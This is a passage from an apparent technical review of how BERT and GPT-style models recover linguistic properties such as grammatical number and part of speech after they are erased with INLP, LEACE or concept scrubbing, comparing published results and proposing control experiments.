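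When only the subject revealed the number, flipping that number at the subject's position in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. BERT's predictions matched the edited number even though the rest of the vector should still have identified the word as *author*, not *authors*. This supports the suspicion that later layers don't restore a noun's number from its identity, or at least not strongly enough to overcome such a large edit.

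Flipping only the subject's number had no effect when the embedded verb also marked the number, so a second source in the sentence can be enough to keep the prediction unchanged. In *The boy that holds the keys*, the verb *holds* is such a source. The roughly 30-point losses for early edits to the noun may therefore average over some Wikipedia sentences in which BERT loses the number entirely and others in which it hardly needs the subject.

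Flipping both the subject and the embedded verb had no effect either, which Hao and Linzen take as evidence that number had spread to still more positions. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Hanna and colleagues that only the subject and the words agreeing with it matter. One possible explanation is that Hao and Linzen found their directions in subject nouns, while BERT encodes the number of verbs differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same directions reversed most of BERT's answers at layer 8 when Hao and Linzen edited every position at once.

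### Nouns and verbs need different erasers

A probe trained on nouns finds a direction along which singular and plural nouns differ. Lasri and colleagues compared the directions for nouns, visible verbs and masked verbs. The noun direction was roughly opposite to the visible-verb direction in the first six layers and nearly perpendicular to it in later layers. Masked and visible verbs had different directions in the first few layers but shared one from layer 6 on.

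In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs systematically got the number of nouns wrong, and vice versa. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous English words may be the reason. *Repair*, for example, is singular as a noun and plural as a verb, and *repairs* is the reverse. A single linear probe trained on both classes could still read number perfectly in both, so a common readout exists, but a probe trained on one class may find a readout that is wrong for the other.

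The edits showed the same separation. Erasers fitted on verbs or masked verbs did no harm at the noun, and the one fitted on nouns did no harm at the masked verb. An eraser fitted on both nouns and verbs affected the noun but had little effect on the masked verb.

We'd expect this for perpendicular directions. If nouns encode number in the first coordinate of a vector and verbs in the second, setting the first to zero leaves a verb's number intact. The lower layers are harder to explain, because opposite directions lie on the same line and a projection removes both. The opposition there was probably only partial, or nouns encode number along enough other directions that removing one doesn't erase it. INLP had to remove between 22 and 70 directions to eliminate number from nouns in layers 1 to 12.

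These crossed edits are also a better control than removing random directions. They remove directions that encode number, but for the wrong class of word, and BERT's predictions barely change. So the damage from the matching eraser is unlikely to be a general effect of deleting a few dozen directions.

If a researcher running a recovery experiment fitted an eraser on nouns and applied it to every word, the verbs' number would largely remain. A later probe might then detect number everywhere, and the researcher might conclude that BERT had recovered it, when much of it had never been removed.

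### How far the result extends

The findings on number come from English sentences and mostly from a single BERT model. Hao and Linzen repeated their main experiment on 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting weights and got similar results, so the findings are unlikely to be a peculiarity of the released model. They also confirmed the shift towards the verb. Directions found in the subject had no effect in layers 10 to 12, but those found at the masked verb reduced accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12.

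Number may also be unusually easy to recover. It has two values, and one word in the sentence determines it, so a single attention head could in principle restore it by copying it from that word, whereas BERT has to combine clues from several words to restore a masked word's part of speech. In languages where adjectives and determiners also agree with the noun, more words carry its number, so recovery might be easier still.

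INLP removed between 13 and 70 directions in layers 1 to 12, whereas LEACE would need to remove only one for a property with two values. This seems to have done little general damage, but the strength of the edits does seem to vary between layers. Erasing number at the verb lowers the score by 33 points at layer 11 but only 23 at layer 12, even though no later layer can restore it there. Differences of 10 points between neighbouring layers may therefore reflect how well INLP worked rather than how much BERT recovered.

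No later study seems to have erased a property at one position and then used probes to follow its return. The closest studies measure the model's predictions instead. The earlier *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) also edited only the masked verb's representation, one layer at a time, and measured agreement, but it changed information about relative clauses rather than number. More recent work on agreement has mostly turned to tracing where number information goes in GPT-style models.

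In one such model, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) replaced the vector at one position with the corresponding vector from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. In early layers, replacing the subject's vector changed the predicted verb. Words between the subject and the verb received number information in the middle layers. An attention head in layer 13 then wrote number along a single direction at the last word, from which the model predicts the verb. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that such a head finds the subject because the noun's key and the last word's query both mark the subject–verb relation, and that the head then copies the noun's number.

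Larger models appear to encode number in a similarly simple way. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) identified a single axis for number at the last word in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, and reversed agreement in generated text by flipping the vectors' component along that axis. Transformers in general may also transfer information between words in early layers and process it in later ones. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) disrupted the vectors of earlier words at different depths, for example by replacing them with random ones, and found that those vectors mattered less in the upper layers. If GPT-style models read little from other words in late layers, a property erased there should be hard to restore, as number is at BERT's masked verb after layer 9. Testing this would require the same single-position edit, with new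 probes on the layers above it.

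## Do the model's predictions recover as well?

In the agreement experiments, BERT chose the wrong verb form more often where the verb's number stayed unreadable. Readability and prediction accuracy often recover together, but either can recover without the other.

### Why they can come apart

BERT scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last layer's vector with a set of weights for that word (this omits a small transformation in between). These weights are fixed after training, so a word's score always depends on the vector's component along the same direction. Suppose the first number in the last vector is 1 for determiners and −1 for adjectives, and BERT multiplies it by 3 to score *the* and by −3 to score *old*. An edit sets this number to 0, and a later layer writes the same information into the second number, which has a weight of 0 for both words. A new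 probe still classifies every word correctly, but *the* and *old* both score 0, so BERT gives them equal probability.

The gold-label control shows how much BERT's predictions depend on its output weights. Elazar and colleagues added gold labels to BERT's vectors, but they had to train new output weights before the model could use the labels.

Recovery can also come too late to help, because layers 4 and 5 may use part of speech to compute something else before it returns at layer 6.

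A probe's average accuracy can also hide which words have recovered. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from the last layer with the words masked, and BERT's prediction accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. BERT had started to put content words where function words belonged, in one case replacing *and* with *rotate*. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of nouns and verbs it predicted rose from 200 to 3,982. The larger drop for determiners makes sense because English has few of them, so knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the same pattern with LEACE, which lowered accuracy by 68 points for determiners and not at all for verbs. If later layers recovered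 part of speech for nouns but not for determiners, a probe could score well while many predictions stayed wrong. The recovery matrices average over all the words, so they can't rule this out.

Predictions can also survive when the property doesn't return. BERT may not need the property, as seems true of phrase boundaries at its last layer, or may already have used it, as with the subject noun's number after layer 8. If the word is visible, its identity is often enough to predict it. Self-repair can also raise the correct word's score without making the property readable again.

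Training can also affect readability and performance differently. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) measured both in 96 post-trained language models, some of which received "concept augmentation" (the paper's term) for all or only some parts of speech. Full augmentation made part of speech more readable than ordinary post-training did, but didn't give the best results on downstream tasks. Augmenting only verbs gave the most consistent gains on those tasks without a comparable rise in readability.

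### Word prediction after removal at one layer

After measuring recovery, Elazar and colleagues removed the same four properties from one layer of BERT-base at a time, ran the remaining layers, and checked how often BERT predicted the right word. They report the difference between this accuracy and the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

When the words were visible, removal at layer 11 harmed the model's predictions most, with drops of 40.99 points for part of speech and 31.09 for named-entity type. This was also the condition in which all four properties were harder to recover after removal from the upper layers, so the prediction and recovery results agree here.

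Removing a property at layer 11 hurt the model's predictions more than removing it at layer 12, where the loss relative to the random control was 27.7 points for part of speech and 9.4 for named entities. After an edit at layer 11, one more layer could repair the vector, but that layer evidently made the predictions worse, perhaps because it had never received vectors like these in training.

Research on other models suggests why late removal hurts predictions so much. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped layers in language models and found that the first half of the network seems to integrate information, while the second half mainly refines the output probabilities using what is already in the vectors. If BERT works similarly, a late edit deletes part-of-speech information just when the model is using it to make its prediction.

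With the words masked, the losses peaked at different layers for different properties. The table compares these layers with the parts of the network where removal was hardest to recover from.

| Property, word masked | Removal hurt prediction most at | Recovery was worst after removal from |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Around layer 3, and layer 12 | Lower layers |
| Named-entity type | Layer 4 | Lower layers |
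| Phrase start | Layers 5 and 7 | Upper layers |
| Phrase end | Layer 6 | Lower and upper layers |

For part of speech and named entities, the edits that later layers failed to undo were also the ones that hurt prediction. BERT recovered part of speech better after it was removed from the upper layers, which may have protected the model's predictions. Layer 12 is an upper layer where this recovery is impossible, because no later layer can undo the edit, so it also fits the pattern for part of speech.

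Phrase boundaries don't fit this pattern. Phrase end was easiest to recover after removal from the middle layers, yet removing it at layer 6 hurt prediction most. Perhaps the layers just after 6 use phrase ends before the information has returned, or perhaps the information returns in directions that the rest of BERT doesn't use. The effect may also be too small to explain. Elazar and colleagues describe the loss for phrase start as not big, and at the last layer, removing either boundary hurt prediction by only about a point more than removing random directions did.

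For visible words, removing a property sometimes improved prediction. This happened with all four properties, at layers whose results Elazar and colleagues plot but don't list. Because they subtract the random control, an improvement may only mean that deleting random directions did more harm. Removing part of speech at an early layer could produce this result, since later layers rebuild most of that property but may be unable to rebuild what the random edit deleted. At the last layer, though, removing phrase boundaries also improved prediction over unedited BERT by 0.2 to 0.3 points, which could easily be noise.

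### The same experiment with LEACE

*LEACE* repeats the single-layer experiment on visible words, using its own method to remove part of speech. Removing it had only a mild effect on BERT's accuracy and loss until layer 8, and accuracy dropped most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that part of speech has its main causal effect on BERT's predictions at layer 11.

Two removal methods therefore give the same location for the peak. This is good evidence that BERT's predictions for visible words can withstand the early removal of part of speech, which later layers mostly recover. It doesn't prove that this recovery protects the predictions, because a visible word's identity also survives the edit, and BERT may need little else to repeat the word.

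The size of the loss is much less certain than its location. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' last-layer results give the following losses for coarse part of speech, in percentage points beyond the loss from removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Word visible | Word masked |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 27.7 | 21.3 |
| INLP, rerun | 17.3 | 21.0 |
| Mean projection | 7.2 | 8.3 |
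| LEACE | 3.8 | 6.3 |

When the words are visible, removing part of speech from BERT's last layer with LEACE harms its predictions less than a quarter as much as removing it with INLP did in the rerun. When the words are masked, the harm is less than a third as large. Most of INLP's effect may therefore come from deleting other information.

LEACE removed 12 directions in both settings, so its row also allows a fairer comparison between them. Predictions lost more when the word was masked, 6.3 points out of 57 compared with 3.8 out of 94. BERT apparently relies more on part of speech when it has to work out the word from context.

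### Why the INLP results disagree

Belrose and colleagues also ran INLP on BERT, and its effect peaked at layer 6. In the original study, which used the same model and also left the words visible, INLP's effect on part of speech peaked at layer 11.

Elazar and colleagues plot the damage from INLP minus the damage from random deletion, whereas Belrose and colleagues plot INLP's full effect. The same results can peak at different layers depending on this choice. Suppose that INLP lowers accuracy by 50 points at layer 6 and 45 at layer 11, and that removing the same number of random directions lowers it by 40 and 5. INLP's full effect is largest at layer 6, but the difference from random deletion is largest at layer 11, where it is 40 points compared with 10 at layer 6.

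Belrose and colleagues included a random control, but it removed only 18 dimensions, to match the number of labels, while INLP removed 360. The control can therefore rule out general damage as the cause of LEACE's effect, but not of INLP's. They acknowledge that the effect of removing hundreds of dimensions is hard to attribute to part of speech.

The edits also differed. Elazar and colleagues stopped INLP when a classifier's accuracy neared the majority baseline, while Belrose and colleagues ran it for a fixed 20 rounds with more labels. The 20-round version probably did more general damage and removed part of speech less completely.

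INLP's random variation could also have moved a peak. With visible words, the two INLP results in the table above differ by more than 10 points at the same layer, although both used the same 12 labels and similar numbers of directions.

The subtraction is probably the most important of these differences, since LEACE has no peak at layer 6 and removes only 17 dimensions. To check this, an experimenter would need to remove 360 random dimensions at each layer. If the damage also peaked at layer 6, INLP's peak there would reflect where BERT is most easily damaged rather than where it uses part of speech.

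### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Concept scrubbing prevents recovery by applying LEACE at every layer in turn:

1. Run a large sample of text through the embedding layer and collect the vectors.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their part-of-speech labels.
3. Apply the edit and run one layer of the model on the edited vectors.
4. Fit a new LEACE edit to that layer's output, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

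Fitting every edit on the unedited model and then applying them all at once can fail, although it is simpler. Suppose that in the unedited model, layer 2 encodes nouns as $(1,0)$ and verbs as $(-1,0)$, carrying the difference over from layer 1. An edit fitted to these vectors removes the first number. Once layer 1 has been edited, layer 2 may rebuild part of speech from word identity and write it into the second number, which gives $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The old edit leaves these vectors unchanged. An edit fitted after the change at layer 1 would remove the second number.

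Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven GPT-style models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on about 4.2 million others, using an automatic tagger to label the words. As a control, they deleted random directions at every layer, drawing new ones for each batch of text.

They measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower is better, and one extra bit halves the probability the model gives to each byte. The last column shows the loss of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

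| Model | No edit | Random directions | Part of speech | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

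For LLaMA 7B, the increase from 0.69 to 1.73 means the typical probability of a correct five-letter word falls from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 400. The model loses nearly half of its advantage over guessing by frequency. Deleting random directions at every layer barely affects the larger models, so making dozens of edits doesn't by itself explain the damage.

Some of the damage must be more general than the loss of part of speech, though. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predict text less well than token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should still assign a high probability to common words like *the*. Erasing part of speech at every layer apparently leaves later layers with inputs they can't process properly.

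The random control doesn't fully account for this kind of damage, because a few random directions usually contain little of the variation in the vectors, while the part-of-speech directions may contain a lot. A stricter control would delete random directions whose removal changes the vectors by the same amount.

The loss also depends on the removal method. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed the same models with SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features, LLaMA 7B's loss rose to 3.24 instead of 1.73. They attribute the difference to collateral damage and note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

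### How much does recovery protect the output?

Removing part of speech from one early layer of BERT barely affects its predictions, but removing it from every layer of LLaMA or Pythia makes their predictions much worse. Recovery might explain the difference. If later layers normally rebuild the property, removing it from one layer would do little damage, while removing it from every layer would do a lot.

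However, the two experiments differ in more than the number of edited layers. BERT was predicting words it could see, while the GPT-style models had to predict the next word from the previous ones. The BERT experiment measures loss in accuracy and the other measures bits per byte, and there is no simple conversion between them. Scrubbing also edits the late layers, and even in BERT a single edit at layer 11 does noticeable damage.

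To measure the protection, we'd need both kinds of removal in one model. Let $L_i$ be the model's loss after removing the property from layer $i$ alone, and $L_{i+}$ its loss after removing it from layer $i$ and every later layer. Let $R_i$ and $R_{i+}$ be the losses after removing random directions from the same layers. Then

$$\text{protection}_i=(L_{i+}-R_{i+})-(L_i-R_i)$$

If later layers never make the property readable again, a single edit at layer $i$ removes it from all of them, so the later edits have nothing to remove and the protection is about 0. Suppose that deleting part of speech from LLaMA 7B's first layer alone raised its loss from 0.69 to 0.75 bits per byte. Scrubbing raises it to 1.73, so the protection would be 0.98 bits per byte, provided that deleting random directions had no effect. If the single edit had already raised the loss to 1.73, the protection would be 0.

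Even this would be an upper estimate, because each later edit can also delete features that only correlate with the property. An experimenter could scrub increasingly long runs of layers to see whether the loss grows gradually or jumps when the edits reach the layers that rebuild the property.

The edits would also have to change the vector that the residual connection carries forward. In LLaMA and Pythia, each block reads a normalised copy of this vector. Belrose and colleagues applied their edits just after normalisation, which suggests that they changed only this copy. A single edit of this kind would leave the property in the original vector, so the next block could read it without any recovery.

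### Scrubbing syntax from small models

Kumon and Yanaka used concept scrubbing for a different purpose in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers, with three encoder and three decoder layers, for either English–Japanese translation or semantic parsing. In the 80,000 training sentences, a phrase such as *in the garden* could modify only a direct object. In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects or subjects.

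The full models handled the new indirect objects correctly 47.0% of the time in translation and 55.3% in semantic parsing. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained model for a subnetwork, a part that does better when the rest is switched off, and found ones that scored 91.4% and 91.2%. On the new subjects, the subnetworks scored 57.0% in translation and 12.4% in semantic parsing.

Scrubbing either phrase boundaries or dependency labels reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero, except that they still got some translations right without dependency labels. An output counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, so accuracy near zero doesn't mean that the models produced nonsense.

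The low probe scores after scrubbing (0% in almost every case and never above 9.7%) are also easy to misread, because they give the share of sentences in which the probe labelled every word correctly, not the share of words. If a probe labelled 80% of words correctly and its errors were independent, it would get every word right in only 11% of ten-word sentences. The highest score came after scrubbing dependency labels, so these labels may have remained partly readable, which could help explain why some translations survived.

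The scrubbing left word meanings mostly intact. Before scrubbing, a probe on the full translation model's encoder could translate every content word correctly in 90.1% of sentences. The figure was 88.8% after scrubbing phrase boundaries and 90.0% after scrubbing dependency labels. The models therefore seem to have failed because they lacked syntactic information rather than word meanings.

Removing information sometimes helped here too. When Kumon and Yanaka removed only information about the phrase boundaries involved in modifying direct objects, the subnetworks handled modified subjects considerably better, especially in semantic parsing. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the models had learned the direct-object pattern too rigidly.

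The study shows that these models need syntax, but not whether they could have recovered it, because it includes no single-layer edits to compare with scrubbing.

### Other comparisons across layers

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa edits BERT's layers one at a time instead of scrubbing them all. Each edit removes a single direction, and the table shows how much it reduces the distance between inputs that differ only in the property.

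| Property | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

Random edits of matched strength changed the distances by less than 1% in either direction. The targeted edits had larger effects in the upper layers, as with part of speech in visible words. This may be only because the property is less spread out in those layers, so a single direction may capture more of it. A change in distance also doesn't necessarily mean that the model's prediction changed.

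Billa also tested behaviour on five tasks, with mixed results. Removing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy at ranking inferences from 59% to 45.7%, but removing it at deeper layers raised accuracy on average. In another task, BERT had to fill in *not* or *never*. Billa considers this task too easy to reveal any damage, since BERT scored 96.3% before the edit.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) offers the closest comparison, within a single model, between disturbing one stretch of layers and disturbing many. It divided the layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and chose 1% of the neurons in each layer because they help to separate similar inputs. One version disturbed these neurons in a single group, and the other disturbed them in that group and all the earlier ones.

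Disturbing only an early group caused the most errors, particularly in subject–verb agreement and ellipsis, while disturbing only a later group had a much weaker effect. As more groups were disturbed, errors increased across all the types of syntax tested. The greater harm from early disturbance is nearly the reverse of the LEACE results on BERT, where early edits did little harm. Llama's later layers evidently couldn't compensate for the early damage, but they may have had less to rebuild from than BERT's. Disturbing neurons changes how a layer computes, whereas LEACE removes one property from the layer's output and leaves much of the evidence for it in place.

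No study seems to have compared removing a linguistic property from one layer with removing it from every layer of the same model. Existing tools would allow this comparison. Concept scrubbing already fits an edit for each layer, and the single-layer runs would only require fitting one edit at a time to the unedited model.

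## Why do lower and upper layers differ?

BERT recovers a deleted property better from some layers than from others, but experiments disagree about which layers those are.

| Property | Vectors edited | After early removal | After late removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, visible words | Every word | Mostly recovers | Recovers much less |
| Part of speech, masked words | The masked word, perhaps also the others | Hardly recovers (layer 2) | Recovers better |
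| Number, masked verb | Only the masked verb | Recovers almost fully | Hardly recovers from layer 10 on |

The last two rows seem to conflict. In both, a mask hides the word, so the model has to infer the property from the rest of the sentence. Yet deleting number at layer 2 does almost no harm, while deleting part of speech there keeps probe accuracy at or below 42% through the top layer.

### One edited position or many

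The conflict may come from how much of the sentence each group edited. Lasri and colleagues edited one word at a time. Elazar and colleagues may well have edited the whole sentence, because they note that they didn't apply the projection to special tokens, which would hardly need mentioning if they had edited only the masked word.

In Lasri and colleagues' results, the effect of deleting number depends on which word is edited. Deleting it from the masked verb does damage only in late layers, whereas deleting it from the subject noun does damage only in early ones. The results for masked part of speech follow the noun's pattern, as we'd expect if the edit had hit the words that supply the property. Hao and Linzen's results suggest that how many positions are edited also matters. When an embedded verb also marked the subject's number, flipping number at both the subject and that verb had no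 effect, but flipping it at every position in layer 8 reversed most of BERT's answers.

This explanation has a gap, though, because a part-of-speech eraser fitted to masked words might leave the neighbouring words' part of speech intact, just as Lasri and colleagues' number eraser for masked verbs did no harm when applied to the noun.

The edit may instead damage information about word order. At layer 2, a masked word's vector contains little besides the mask token's embedding, its position, and what two rounds of attention have added. Elazar and colleagues point out that a word's position correlates with its syntactic function; for example, the last token of a sentence is usually punctuation. INLP would therefore delete some position information, and would do so throughout the sentence if applied to every word. In *The engineers from Oslo [mask] the old bridge*, later layers could still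 detect *the*, but might lack the information that it comes right after the gap. Training a probe for position on the vectors before and after the edit would show whether this happens.

If the researchers edited only the masked word, the result is harder to explain. Part of speech can be read accurately at masked positions only towards the last layers, so most of it must become readable after layer 2. Deleting the little that is readable at layer 2 shouldn't stop later layers from getting the rest from unedited words, unless the edit also disrupts the masked word's attention to those words.

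Three versions of the layer 2 edit would help to separate these explanations. The table gives the recovery that each predicts.

| Cause of the poor recovery | Edit the masked word | Edit the other words | Edit all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other words lose their clues | Good | Poor | Poor |
| The masked word can't collect clues | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Attention can't match positions | Poor | Poor | Poor |

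Researchers should also run the same three edits for number. If erasing number from every word at layer 2 prevented later layers from recovering it at the verb, the apparent conflict would largely disappear. If later layers still recovered it, the difference would have to come from the properties themselves.

### Gathering context, then rebuilding the word

Editing many positions could explain why removing a property in early layers does so much damage to predictions of masked words, but not why removing it in later layers does less. Later removal may do less damage because BERT has already produced a prediction for the missing word by then.

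In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained separate transformers of the same design on the same data to translate, predict the next word, or fill in masked words as BERT does. To estimate how much information the vectors at each layer contain about the input token, they clustered the vectors from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token.

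In the masked-word model, this information fell in the lower layers and rose again in the top two. Voita and colleagues call the two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. They infer that the regained information came from other words' vectors, because later layers can't recover information that is missing from all of an earlier layer's vectors.

They also looked at tokens they had replaced with random words. At higher layers, the vectors for these tokens contained less information about the random word and more about the original. Masked tokens formed a separate cluster in the first layer, then spread out as the model distinguished between words such as *is*, *are*, *was* and *were*. They also found that the identity of a word's neighbours mattered most at the second layer and less after that.

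If BERT works in the same way, the vector at a masked position in an upper layer contains a guess at the missing word, and deleting part of speech can leave some of that guess intact. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from the last layer, BERT still predicted 33% of masked words correctly, down from 57%. If the deletion were made a few layers earlier, the remaining layers might recover the part of speech from the guess. Layer 2 would be too early for this, because the vector would not yet contain a guess.

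This would also explain why number behaves differently. A vector that still suggests *go* or *goes* is enough to identify the missing word as a verb, but not to tell whether it is singular or plural. Once number is removed, BERT has to get it from the subject or another word again, and the layers after 10 seem unable to do that.

One could test this idea by training a classifier to identify the missing word from the edited vectors at the removal layer. If the idea is right, later layers should recover part of speech mainly for the words that the classifier gets right.

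The timing also roughly fits. Voita and colleagues' models had six layers, so token reconstruction began two thirds of the way up. In BERT, erasing number at the masked verb starts to do damage after layer 8 of 12, which is also two thirds. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison involves different models and only one property. In GPT-style models, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that later layers have minimal effect on predictions for future tokens, which also suggests that most of the exchange between words happens earlier.

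Recovery experiments test how late a model can still gather context, whereas Voita and colleagues measured what models do when undisturbed. For example, BERT can still restore much of the verb's number after an edit at layer 9, although in an ordinary sentence it no longer needs the noun's number by then. These experiments can't show when a model normally gathers the information, because an edit may make the model rely on a route that usually contributes little.

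### Does BERT work like a pipeline?

A visible word's identity is available from the start, and it usually determines the word's part of speech. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before any attention. Any later layer that can map words to their usual parts of speech could therefore rebuild most of the removed part-of-speech information.

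BERT's upper layers still contain word identity, so identity alone doesn't explain why recovery gets worse after layer 7. The last layer identifies 94% of visible words. In Voita and colleagues' masked-word model, identity was weakest below the top two layers. If BERT is similar, recovery that depended only on identity should improve again near the top. BERT's upper layers seem to retain the word but lack the computation that derives its part of speech.

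Research on newer models locates a related computation, detokenization, in the lower layers. Language models split many words into several tokens, and detokenization combines these into a representation of the whole word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the hypothesis that this is the first stage of processing, and identifies parts of detokenization from a model's weights without running the model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that detokenization was concentrated in the first 6 to 30% of layers in twelve language models. In layer 1, a few attention heads send a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last token, and the feed-forward block combines the signal with that token's existing representation.

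Detokenization usually happens in the first 30% of layers, which in BERT-base would end between layers 3 and 4. Yet part of speech recovers after removal from layers as high as 7, so if BERT looks it up from the word, it must be able to do so well above the usual detokenization layers.

To test whether the upper layers lack this computation, an experimenter could delete part of speech at layer 10, then run the edited vectors through layers 4 to 7 again before passing them to layer 11. If the property came back, the vectors must have contained enough information to rebuild it. Unedited vectors would have to go through the same sequence of layers as a control, because layers aren't fully interchangeable. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reviews earlier work that found language models remarkably robust to skipping or swapping layers on most tasks, so the test might work.

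Tenney and colleagues proposed a broader account, in which BERT processes language in roughly the order of a traditional software pipeline. They trained a series of probes, each of which could use a weighted average of all the layers up to $\ell$. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)})-\mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

where $P^{(\ell)}$ is the probe with access to layers 0 to $\ell$. They then calculated an average layer, weighted by these gains:

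$$\bar E_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a probe on a three-layer model scores 89 with layer 0 alone, then 94, 96 and 97 as it gains access to each further layer. The gains are 5, 2 and 1, so the average layer, weighted by gain, is $(5+4+3)/8=1.5$.

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, part of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). BERT-base followed the same general order. *Model Internal Sleuthing* describes a similar order in its summary of earlier research on BERT and GPT-2, with surface features and word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle, and meaning in the upper layers.

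The gain $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ measures only what a layer adds to the layers below it. If layer 5 recomputes part of speech from word identity, the gain doesn't include this, because the probe can already read part of speech from layer 0. Deleting part of speech at layer 4 would expose the recomputation. Recovery experiments can therefore find layers that can compute a property already readable from earlier layers, but they can't show that the property normally depends on those layers.

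Elazar and colleagues contrast Tenney and colleagues' pipeline with their own finding that deleting a visible word's part of speech hurts BERT's predictions most at layer 11. The two results are compatible because a property can become readable in early layers and still matter most to the output in later ones. Tenney and colleagues caution that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

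They also found cases where the upper layers use context to revise an earlier classification. In *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, probes on BERT-base first label Toronto as a place, then change the label to organisation (here, a sports team) once they identify it as the thing being "smoked". Recovery after late removal would require the upper layers to do this for most names, not just a few ambiguous ones.

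### How many layers are left

Late removal also leaves BERT fewer layers in which to recover the property. If only the number of remaining layers mattered, cells with the same distance $j-i$ would show the same recovered fraction. The ranges that Elazar and colleagues quote don't show whether this is true for visible words. For masked words, the number of remaining layers can't be the main explanation, because BERT fails to recover part of speech in the ten layers after removal at layer 2, but needs only four layers to restore a verb's grammatical number after removal at layer 8.

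The explanation for visible words could also be tested on BERT-large. Tenney and colleagues found that information about a given property tends to be concentrated at the same relative depth in both sizes of BERT. In BERT-base, recovery gets worse after layer 7, when five layers remain. In BERT-large, it should get worse after layer 19 if recovery depends on the number of layers left, or after layer 14 if it depends on relative depth.

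### Side effects of the edit

INLP might also remove more directions from some layers than from others, and so destroy more of the information that BERT needs to recover the property. Elazar and colleagues report the number of directions removed only for the last layer.

The results for grammatical number suggest that how many directions are removed isn't the main cause. Lasri and colleagues removed 44 directions from the masked verb at layer 7 without any loss of agreement, but removing 22 at layer 10 lowered BERT's agreement by 29 points. For masked part of speech, the explanation probably predicts the wrong trend. INLP stops when a new classifier can't beat the baseline, so it may need fewer rounds in the lower layers, where there is less to remove. Early removal should then do less damage than later removal. Repeating the matrices with LEACE, which needs to remove only a few directions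 at any layer, would settle the question.

An edit can also produce vectors unlike any that the next layer received during training. Earlier research had already shown, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues note, that INLP makes random changes to the vectors in addition to removing the property. Even removing the right direction can cause trouble if the vectors aren't centred on zero. Let $P$ be the projection onto the removed directions and $\mu$ the mean vector. INLP and a centred alternative are

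$$x'_{\text{INLP}}=x-Px \qquad\text{and}\qquad x'_{\text{centred}}=x-P(x-\mu)$$

Suppose nouns average 12 along the removed direction and verbs average 8, with both equally common. INLP moves every word to 0, a value the next layer may never have received as input. The centred edit moves every word to 10, halfway between the two classes. Both edits remove the difference between nouns and verbs along that direction, so comparing recovery after each would show how much moving the average from 10 to 0 affects recovery. LEACE already includes this centring.

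Some layers may tolerate unusual inputs better than others. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* cites work by Lad and others, who found that language models are sensitive to skipping early or late layers but not middle ones. If edited vectors disrupt BERT in the same way, recovery should be worst after early and late removal. Phrase end in masked words follows that pattern, but part of speech doesn't in either setting. A better test would add a control to every cell of the matrix, removing random directions whose deletion changes the vectors as much as the real edit does. If later probes lost as much accuracy after the control as after the real edit, unfamiliar vectors would explain most of the loss.

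### Which layers create the property?

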